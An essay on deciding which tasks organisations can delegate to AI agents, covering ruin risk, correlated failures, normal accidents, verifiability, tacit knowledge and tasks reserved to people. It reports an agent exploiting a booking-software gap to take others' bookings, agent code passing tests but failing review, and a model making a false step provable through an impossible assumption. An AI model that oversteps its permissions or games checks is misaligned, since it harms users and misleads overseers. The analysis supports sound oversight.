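Suppose a task earns a shop worth $500,000 a profit of $10,000 in 99 months out of 100, and in the remaining month an error bankrupts it. The average result is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 500,000, a gain of $4,900 a month. An investor who owned a thousand such shops might accept that, because the survivors' profits would cover the failures. The owner of a single shop never receives the average. The chance that the shop is still trading after five years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, and once bankrupt it can't earn the money back. The problem is worse when an error kills someone, because the person who dies gets no share of the gains.

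A rule that bars agents from every task with any chance of ruin is too strict. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this kind of precaution, taken seriously, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some small chance of disaster. For example, a hospital might keep an agent from watching patients' monitors overnight because a missed alarm could kill someone, but it then relies on a tired nurse, who can also miss an alarm.

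Sunstein's objection rules out requiring zero risk, but an organisation can still set a maximum risk. The shop's owner might accept a 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy from this task over ten years, or about one in 12,000 each month. The task above carries more than a hundred times that monthly risk.

It is hard to show that an agent meets such a standard. By a common statistical rule of thumb, seeing no failures in *N* trials supports 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/*N*. To show a rate below one in 12,000 a month, the shop would need 36,000 months, or 3,000 years, without a failure. A successful six-month trial therefore provides almost no evidence about a risk this rare. The owner can, however, limit the loss, for instance by giving the agent a separate account that never holds more than the shop can afford to lose in a month. The shop then can't go bankrupt from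 that cause, and it makes sense to average again. For ruinous losses, a cap on the blast radius is therefore more useful than evidence of the agent's skill.

The damage from some tasks cannot be capped in this way, such as when an agent gives a patient a fatal dose of a drug. For these tasks, the organisation has to compare the agent's risk with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. If it cannot show that the agent is at least as safe, it has good grounds for a conditional exclusion.

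### Access, speed and copies

To estimate how far an error can spread, an organisation has to start from the agent's action space. It can list every login and connection the agent holds, and the worst thing each allows. That list may still be too short, because the action space also includes anything that the systems the agent can reach don't block. Andrew never gave his agent authority over other people's bookings, but the gym's software left them unprotected and the agent found the gap. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that the AI had not created the weakness, but had found it faster than a person ever would. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told the same publication that the newest leading models would usually refuse to do such a thing. A model that usually refuses may still sometimes go ahead, so the gym would have been safer with a check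 in its own software.

Speed increases the damage per minute. If the refund agent had a finance clerk's login that let it make one payment a second, the error in the worked example would produce 60 wrong refunds a minute instead of two. If nobody noticed for the same ten hours, the lasting loss would rise from $30,000 to $900,000. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when its faulty trading software placed orders far faster than a human trader could have.

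Agents also work alone for longer. Most uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, last less than a minute, but Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If the user is away, a mistake can go unnoticed for the whole stretch. ASD guidance from July 2026 advised organisations to set up live monitoring, alerts for abnormal behaviour and ways to halt an agent while it works.

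Copies of one agent are harder to compare with human staff because they can all make the same mistake at once. If 100 clerks each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a new refund policy, and they read it independently, on average one gets it wrong and the chance that all 100 do is practically nil. If 100 copies of an agent share a model with the same 1 per cent chance of misreading the policy, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 get it wrong. A test that measures only the average error rate would show no difference between the two groups.

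The investor with a thousand shops is also less protected if every shop uses the same agent, because they may all fail in the same month and leave no survivors to cover the losses. After the gym story, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) made the related point that billions of agents would multiply the consequences of every loophole they learn to exploit. One remedy is to introduce an agent, and every later change to it, in one place at a time. ASD also recommends incremental deployment. The shop could try the new policy on one agent in 100 and check the evening accounts before giving it to the rest.

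### Normal accidents

The discussion so far treats the error as a single fault with a traceable effect. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the worst accidents in some systems have no single cause, and that no amount of care will prevent them all. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted in 1979. A pump failed, and then a relief valve stuck open while an indicator in the control room made it appear shut. The operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling water. Each fault was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

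Perrow identified two properties that make such accidents likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station mostly affects the next, and everyone can see it. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last in a fixed order, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

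He also thought management could not solve the problem. Complex interactions need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling needs central control and drilled responses, and an organisation can't fully have both. Extra safety devices may help, but they add parts that can interact in new ways.

Several connected agents can have both properties. Suppose the refund agent marks 500 vases as returned by mistake. The stock system now shows a surplus, so a pricing agent cuts the price, and an advertising agent promotes the bargain. By lunchtime the shop has sold hundreds of vases it doesn't have. Every agent after the first did its job correctly, so testing each of them alone would not have revealed the fault.

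Perrow argued that society should abandon a technology if its potential for catastrophe was high and the alternatives were cheap enough, and he put nuclear weapons and nuclear power in that group. He wanted tighter restrictions on some shipping and on genetic engineering, which he thought too useful to abandon. He thought modest improvements would be enough for chemical plants, mining and aviation. He gave little weight to the operators' record, because he expected a serious accident eventually however good they were.

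An organisation can use the same test on a task. A refund agent has little potential for catastrophe, so the shop can keep it and improve it. If an agent could open a dam's floodgates, and the alternative is to keep paying the operator who already works there, then by this test the agent should not be given the task. Any harm the alternative does also has to count. Critics of Perrow's verdict on nuclear power have a strong point on this, because air pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents have.

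A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed his pessimism. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a large electricity company, which had few serious accidents despite their hazardous work. The group attributed this to spare staff and equipment, constant training, a habit of reporting mistakes, and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Researchers call such organisations "high-reliability organisations".

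Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's better fitted the record of near-disasters. Some safeguards had created new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, near the early-warning radar station at Thule. Its crew was there to check whether the station was intact if contact was lost. If the crash had destroyed the station, it could have looked like the attack the crew was there to report. Perrow's theory also has a weakness. A long run without accidents never refutes it, because its defenders can always say that the accident has yet to come.

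The Berkeley group's evidence is less reassuring for organisations with agents than it might seem. A carrier's crew practises the same landings repeatedly, on equipment that changes slowly. A shop whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months has no comparable experience. The shop can loosen the coupling more easily than it can acquire a carrier crew's discipline, for example by passing returns to the stock system once a night, in a batch that a clerk checks first.

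## Verifiability: whether anyone can tell that the work was done right

The formula for lasting loss assumes that somebody eventually notices the error. If an agent refunds too much, the shop's accounts show it by evening. If it wrongly tells a customer that a glazed bowl is safe for food, perhaps nobody will ever connect the illness with the answer. To judge whether people could tell good work from bad in time, an organisation can ask four questions about a task:

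- Can anyone state what a correct result would be? The returns policy mostly does this for refunds. For a reply to an angry customer, experienced clerks may know a good one when they see it and be unable to say why.
- Can anyone check the result against that statement? A shop can define the best supplier as the one that would deliver most reliably, but it never sees how the suppliers it turned down would have done.
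- What does checking cost compared with doing the work? Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute. Checking a translation means reading both texts closely, which can take a large part of the time needed to translate.
- Does the answer arrive before the harm? A bank learns whether a loan was sound when the borrower repays or defaults, long after it has paid out the money.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. The bank, for example, can define a sound loan exactly and check with almost no effort whether a loan was sound, but only when it is too late.

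### When delegation pays

Delegating a task saves money only if

*agent's cost + cost of checking + expected loss from missed errors < cost of a person doing the work*

The expected loss from an agent's work is its error rate, times the share of errors that the check misses, times the average loss from each missed error. An error found too late to prevent the harm counts as missed. The cost of checking includes redoing work that fails the check, and the cost of having a person do the work includes losses from that person's mistakes.

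Suppose the shop is considering an agent for two jobs, matching a month's payments to orders and judging whether a new supplier is reliable. Each job takes a clerk four hours at $30 an hour. The clerk gets either job wrong one time in 100 and the agent one time in ten, and a wrong result costs $2,000. The clerk's expected cost per job is therefore $120 + 0.01 × $2,000 = $140.

The clerk checks the matching by comparing the totals and looking into a few odd entries. This takes ten minutes and misses 5 per cent of errors, mostly pairs that cancel out. The clerk has to check the report on the supplier by rereading the accounts and calling other customers, which takes three hours and still misses 40 per cent of errors.

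| | Matching payments | Judging a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Checking | $5.00 | $90.00 |
| Redoing work that fails the check | $11.40 | $7.20 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | $10.00 | $80.00 |
| **Total with the agent** | **$28.40** | **$179.20** |
| **Clerk alone** | **$140.00** | **$140.00** |

The agent is equally good at both jobs. Without a check, either would cost 2 + 0.1 × 2,000 = $202, so the matching is worth delegating because its check is cheap and reliable.

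If a better agent brought the error rate on suppliers below 6.9 per cent, the shop would save money by delegating the job without checking the reports. But the shop can estimate that rate only from the same poor check. A clerk who misses 40 per cent of the errors finds six bad reports in 100 when there are ten. A manager who takes 6 per cent as the true error rate calculates that unchecked reports would cost $122 each (2 + 0.06 × 2,000), drops the check, and actually pays $202 each.

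The condition uses averages, so it cannot be relied on for losses that could ruin the organisation. Those still require a limit on how much damage a failure can do.

### Passing the test and doing the job

Most checks measure something related to good work rather than good work itself. Programmers, for example, write automated tests that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. These tests take little time or effort to run, so programming seems to be one of the easiest tasks to verify. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has twice compared the results of such tests with the judgment of people who read the code.

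METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's work passed the project developers' own tests 38 per cent of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was fit to be merged into the project as it stood, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task required.

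The researchers estimated that repairing those four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, but on these figures the agent's unacceptable work still saves time if a reviewer can find what is wrong in less than the remaining 52 minutes.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers from three open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the AI-written changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. METR counted that rate as a score of 100, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance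 rate scored 50. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were just untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

Human developers normally get feedback, but the agents had one attempt and got none, and METR does not claim to have found a lasting limit on their ability. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current agents would probably do better. However good the agent is, though, the tests still leave out whatever their writers did not think of or could not express.

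Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that some tests in coding benchmarks were too strict because developers had written them to confirm one particular change rather than to recognise every valid solution. Of the 27 problems METR examined for this, only one had a valid change that the tests had rejected. False alarms do less harm than missed errors, but each adds to the work of checking.

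### What happens to the part nobody measures

An incomplete measure does more damage once rewards depend on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why for human employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides attention among several activities, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given.

Suppose a machinist splits the day between making items and maintaining the machine, and the employer, who can measure only the number of items, pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each one. An hour of maintenance takes as much effort as an hour of production but earns no bonus, so the machinist gains by neglecting the machine, however small the bonus is. Without the bonus, a machinist who is willing to do a fair day's work for the wage has no reason to favour either activity and can divide the day as the employer asks. A flat wage can therefore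 be best even when output is easy to count. In general, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for any other activity that competes with it for attention.

Agents aren't paid bonuses, but developers train models partly by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. METR suggested in 2025 that this could make models better at work that software can score than at other work. A shop can produce a similar effect without training a model by trying several settings for its agent and keeping the one that closes the most complaints an hour. The comparison with the machinist is limited because a model has no fixed working day to divide between the two kinds of work and may improve at both.

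Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies apply to agents too. One is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. In a refund case, the shop could have the agent check the records and leave the customer's grievance to a clerk. The other remedy is to restrict what workers may do when nobody can measure how well they do it. For an agent, that means tight permission limits on the work that is hardest to judge.

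In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny considered the related problem of when a government should run a service itself instead of paying a contractor. No contract can specify everything that matters, and a contractor who keeps any savings will look hard for them, including savings that lower quality in ways the contract does not forbid. A public employee has less reason to cut costs or to invent improvements. The case for keeping a service in-house is therefore strongest when cost-cutting could badly damage quality that a contract cannot specify, and when innovation matters little. Their main example was prisons, where a contract can fix the size of the cells but can hardly define when a guard is right to use force. They thought the case for contracting out refuse collection was much better.

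A shop that pays a software supplier for each complaint its agent closes has signed a contract of this kind. The supplier earns more if the agent wears customers down until they give up, because those complaints can still count as closed. Before delegating, the shop can list the ways the agent or its supplier could cut costs while following the instructions to the letter, and ask how much harm the worst of them would do. Competition gives some protection if customers would notice and go elsewhere, but it does not protect people who cannot leave, such as prisoners or benefit claimants.

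### When software can prove its own work

Checking is also improving, and for some software it has improved enough to change whether the work can be handed to an agent. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a small program, the proof checker, can verify mechanically. The agent can guess or make things up while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Tomašev and colleagues use formal verification as an example of work that can be delegated without trusting whoever does it.

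Formally verifying software used to take too much work for most projects. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

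*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem's system started from the libraries' existing "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. The system combined each test with its library and automatically turned the result into a theorem that the program ends normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker verified it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. The project found hundreds of bugs this way.

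These proofs cover every input up to the size limit, whereas an ordinary test tries only some. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86 chips, which are far more widely used. In the cost condition, a proof reduces checking to some computing time and the share of missed errors to almost nothing. An organisation can then safely delegate the task to an untrusted agent, provided that the theorem covers everything the organisation cares about.

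### What a proof does not cover

That proviso is hard to meet. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this never fails is valid. But a program that twice asks for 40 bytes from a 64-byte source will read 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the total length instead of with what is left. Lim and colleagues wrote broader tests for 29 real libraries, intended to cover every permitted way of using them. It is harder to prove that these tests never fail, and Lim and colleagues published them as a challenge for others.

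The danger is greater when an agent writes both the proof and the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe researchers asking a model to formalise a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the software's checks, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original. Using an AI model as the reviewer helps only partly, since in a third study such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

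A proof also depends on assumptions about the underlying software and hardware. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the developer concerned, describes how a bug in a lower layer of a formally verified cryptographic library caused it to produce wrong outputs. Some proofs also cover less than people think. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it was working with another firm to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a program ran correctly. Seven months later, Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discussed a bug in the system and explained that the verification had established strong properties, but only for certain parts.

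For some work, people have already agreed on a specification. When Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents' statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The shop has no such agreed statement of its returns policy, let alone of what makes a reply to a complaint fair. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that correctness becomes harder to define the closer software is to its users. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

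Proofs therefore move the human work from checking results to approving the specification, which becomes a step reserved for humans. The agent's permissions also need to prevent it from changing the specification afterwards, and its changes to the program need monitoring. Anthropic and Theorem penalised Claude's repairs and kept an audited log of them, partly to discourage it from rewriting a program so that it trivially could not crash.

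### Signs that a check is weaker than it looks

Disagreement among reviewers is an early sign that work may be hard to verify. In a METR study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Changing standards may explain some of these rejections, but they still mean that one maintainer's approval was only moderate evidence of quality.

An organisation can use disagreement between reviewers to estimate how many errors they all miss. Suppose two clerks separately check the same 500 cases. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 errors found by both. The second clerk caught half of the first clerk's errors, so presumably caught about half of all the errors. That puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, since both clerks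 will tend to miss those.

A check that never finds an error should also cause concern. If an agent gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, the chance that 200 in a row are all correct is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. If all 200 pass, either the agent is much better than anyone thought or the check isn't working. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a data store. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the model from a well-known paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

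The shop can test its check by planting errors. If a manager mixes 20 wrong refunds into the clerk's normal cases and the clerk catches 12, the check misses about 40 per cent of wrong refunds. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 20 to 65 per cent. Planted errors also show only whether the clerk can catch mistakes the manager thought of.

Customers, auditors or rivals tend to find the mistakes nobody anticipated, and they find them later. For every error, the organisation should record who found it and how long after the work was done. If outsiders find most of the errors, the organisation's own check is catching little. If outsiders take six months to find them, the organisation should use six months as the time to detect when it calculates the lasting loss, even if its own check takes ten minutes.

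## Tacit knowledge: tasks that depend on what nobody has written down

Checking an agent's work takes someone who can recognise an error, and skilled people often do that using tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

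Office work relies a good deal on tacit knowledge. Suppose a clerk at the online shop reads a refund claim that meets every line of the returns policy, but hesitates and calls the courier's depot, which the policy doesn't mention. An agent that has only the policy would pay the claim, and the refund would look correct to a manager reading the log.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three things. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by taking part.

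In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins writes that relational knowledge stays unwritten "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins saw this in the early 1970s, when he studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. None of them managed it from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had dealt with people who already had a working laser, and much of what they learned from them was relational.

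The three kinds usually occur together, and they all feel the same to someone who lacks the knowledge. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it cannot judge how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective. An organisation still has to separate the kinds, because they require different decisions.

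| Kind | At the shop | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Clerks ring the depot about parcels for certain blocks of flats | Find the rule, write it down and give it to the agent |
| Somatic | A packer feels that a vase is loose in its box | Test whether a machine gets the same result in its own way |
| Collective | Clerks sense when an old customer deserves an exception | Let the agent prepare the case and reserve the decision for a clerk |

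Somatic knowledge matters little to an agent that works only in software. It can matter a great deal in physical work. Boeing, for example, gave fuselage work back to mechanics after its robots struggled with it. But a machine doesn't have to imitate the packer's hands if a scale and a camera can detect the same loose vases.

Collins thought that nobody could make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he denied making a prophecy and allowed that some genius might explain it tomorrow. Language models have since weakened the example of language. They write fluent English although nobody ever gave them a complete set of its rules, so machines may be able to learn what people cannot spell out. But the models had an enormous written record of English to learn from, and almost no such record exists of ten clerks' sense of what they owe an old customer.

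### When an expert's intuition deserves weight

An expert who can't explain a judgment may be using real skill or may just be confident. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines how to tell the difference. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often right. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

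Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By asking them about particular incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers checked the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme, so much of the nurses' knowledge could be taught.

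Feeling sure of a judgment doesn't show that it is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had a knack for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

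People are also often more expert at some parts of their job than others. An auditor may be good at assessing unpaid invoices but much worse at recognising signs of fraud, so the organisation has to ask about each kind of judgment separately. The shop's packer learns within a week whether a doubtful parcel broke, but a clerk who refuses a suspicious claim seldom finds out whether the customer was honest, and so may learn very little from ten years of refusing claims.

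Where the conditions are not met, keeping a task from a machine so that an expert can use intuition does little good. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas make better use of weak cues because they apply them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein still wanted people to supervise any formula that replaces human judgment, because changing circumstances can make it obsolete.

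### Polanyi's paradox and the reply to it

In 2014 the MIT economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating what people do without being able to explain how. Because programmers had to specify every step in advance, computers took over work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, while people kept doing much of the rest, from managing others to cleaning hotel rooms. In one of Autor's examples, a cleaner sees that a drink can on the floor is probably rubbish and that a perfume bottle beside it probably fell there. If nobody can state the rule behind such a judgment, programmers can't write it into software, and tacit knowledge looks like a lasting barrier to automation.

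A model trained on examples, however, doesn't need anyone to write down the rule. It can learn to recognise chairs, although nobody has produced a definition that includes rocking chairs and excludes tables. In an early example, a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinicians had made from personality tests. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the models were consistent.

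Autor has accepted the reply. In his *LAIbor Economics* lecture slides (Autor, 2026), he uses the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to explain how AI differs from traditional computing. He has also used the term "Polanyi's revenge" for the irony that the model now has knowledge it cannot explain to people. A manager can read a conventional program to see whether it includes the call to the depot, but has to test a trained model on cases to find out.

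The claim that experts have something machines lack is still common, in a weaker form. Autor and James Manyika, in a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Goforth's *Does AI Replace the Expert?*, include tacit knowledge among the things that experts often bring and "today's AI models cannot". According to MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026), a Forbes article went further in August 2026 and cited Polanyi's paradox to explain why AI cannot mimic an executive's intuition. Executives are an odd choice for this argument, because their big strategic decisions are rare and the results arrive years later, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened. Kahneman and Klein thought that many celebrated gut decisions in business owed more to luck than to genius.

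### What the freelance projects show

Paid work offers a better test than either side's examples. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals, mostly Upwork freelancers, had already completed. The projects included animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, and took a median of 11.5 hours. Each agent received the original brief and files. Three evaluators then compared each result with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

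The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead, so an agent had to meet standards that nobody had fully written down. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that those standards were real.

In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name scored 41.3 per cent and that the next-best model in its table, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3 per cent.

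Some of that rise has nothing to do with tacit knowledge. In 2025 the evaluators found corrupted or empty files in 17.6 per cent of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7 per cent. In one kind of failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. An agent will score higher just by finishing the job and saving it properly. But the most common fault, in 45.6 per cent of submissions, was poor quality, and an agent could hardly have reached 41.3 per cent without also meeting many of the unwritten standards.

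The index also leaves out knowledge of a particular firm, which is the kind the shop would worry about most. The freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, and they warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. The projects therefore test knowledge of a trade, which a model can learn from many public examples.

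Tacit content is a weak ground for an absolute exclusion, because an agent's lack of feel for a task may be temporary, and the score for this kind of skill rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. It is a stronger ground for a conditional exclusion, because the organisation cannot see what the agent lacks. Tomašev and colleagues note that experienced people misjudge what less experienced colleagues know, and so give them incomplete instructions. A new clerk can fill the gaps by overhearing someone ring the depot. An agent doesn't overhear such calls, and a better model won't help if the missing fact isn't in any document it can reach.

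### Testing the written procedure

An organisation can look for the missing knowledge before it delegates the task:

1. The people who do the task write down how they do it, and list every document and system they consult.
2. A manager draws a random sample of past cases and hides the decisions.
3. A competent outsider, who knows the trade but has never worked there, decides each case from the written procedure alone and notes every question they would have liked to ask.
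4. The manager counts the cases in which the experts departed from the outsider's answer, and asks the experts why. Questions about one particular case work better than "how do you do this?", as they did with the nurses.
5. Somebody sits with the experts for a few days and looks for rules that exist only as phone calls or habits. Whom do they ring? What goes wrong when one of them is on holiday?
6. The experts correct the procedure, and the outsider tries it on new cases.

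The agent can then decide the same cases from the same text. If the agent and the outsider both get a case wrong, the text is probably incomplete. If only the agent does, the agent is more likely to be at fault.

Suppose the shop borrows a clerk from another retailer and tries this on 200 past refund claims. The outsider agrees with the shop's clerks on 164 and disagrees on 36. The clerks then correct the procedure, and the outsider decides 200 new claims.

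| Why the clerks departed from the outsider's answer | First 200 claims | Next 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that nobody had written down | 18 | 2 |
| Unclear wording in the procedure | 8 | 0 |
| A judgment the clerks share but cannot explain | 6 | 7 |
| A mistake by the clerk | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **36** | **12** |

Of the 18 unwritten rules in the first round, 11 were to call the depot, whose drivers mark parcels as delivered when they have left them with a neighbour. The other seven came from a promise the owner once made by telephone to give certain cafés 60 days to return goods. This was relational knowledge, and a paragraph of text covered most of it.

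Rewriting did not help with the shared judgments. All seven in the second round concerned photographs of broken goods that the clerks thought looked wrong. Photographs of broken goods came with 30 of the 200 claims, so the shop can send all claims of this kind to a clerk as a reserved step. It should also find out whether the clerks are right, since they rarely get feedback on a refusal. It could check by having the courier collect the broken goods for a month. If the claims the clerks doubted prove false no more often than the others, the clerks have no expertise here to protect.

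That leaves 170 claims with two misses, or 1.2 per cent. If the shop had set a limit of 2 per cent in advance, the agent would appear to meet it, but with so few claims the true rate could be about 4 per cent. The shop would need roughly 850 claims at the same rate of misses to be 95 per cent confident of meeting its limit. If it receives 1,000 claims a month and sends 15 per cent of them to a clerk, it would have enough after one month. During that month, the agent could decide claims without paying them, while the clerks carry on as before and the manager compares the answers.

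The test can only find rules that the sampled cases needed. A rule about product recalls won't appear if the shop had no recall that year, so the clerks should also work through a few invented emergencies. The records will also leave out anything the staff settled by phone without opening a case.

The shop has to do all this while its clerks still handle refunds, because skills fade once a machine does the work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating entry-level tasks can keep younger workers from acquiring tacit skills at all. Once the experienced clerks have left, the manager can still count the cases in which their old decisions differ from the outsider's, but has nobody to ask why.

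## Tasks reserved to people by law, responsibility or principle

Objections based on the damage an agent could do, the difficulty of checking its work or the knowledge it lacks all weaken as agents improve. A case for never giving a task to agents needs an argument that would still hold if the agent made fewer errors than any person. One example is the shop founder's view that a customer with a grievance is owed a response from a human being.

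### Decisions computers ought not to make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists proposed treating patients with such programs, which appalled him. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but argued, in a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, that "they ought not be given such tasks". He thought they might sometimes reach correct decisions, but on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept.

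Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as computation, which somebody can ultimately program, and choosing as a product of judgment, which can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Suppose a judge and a program both settle on two years in prison. The judge has some idea of what two years away from one's children means, and for Weizenbaum that matters even though the sentence is the same.

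John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered "nothing". In a review, he called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent".

Weizenbaum's book contains two different rules. He wrote that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This rule would no longer apply if a machine became wise enough. He also wrote that it was obscene to put a computer in a role that involves respect, understanding and love between people, an objection that would hold however much the machine improved.

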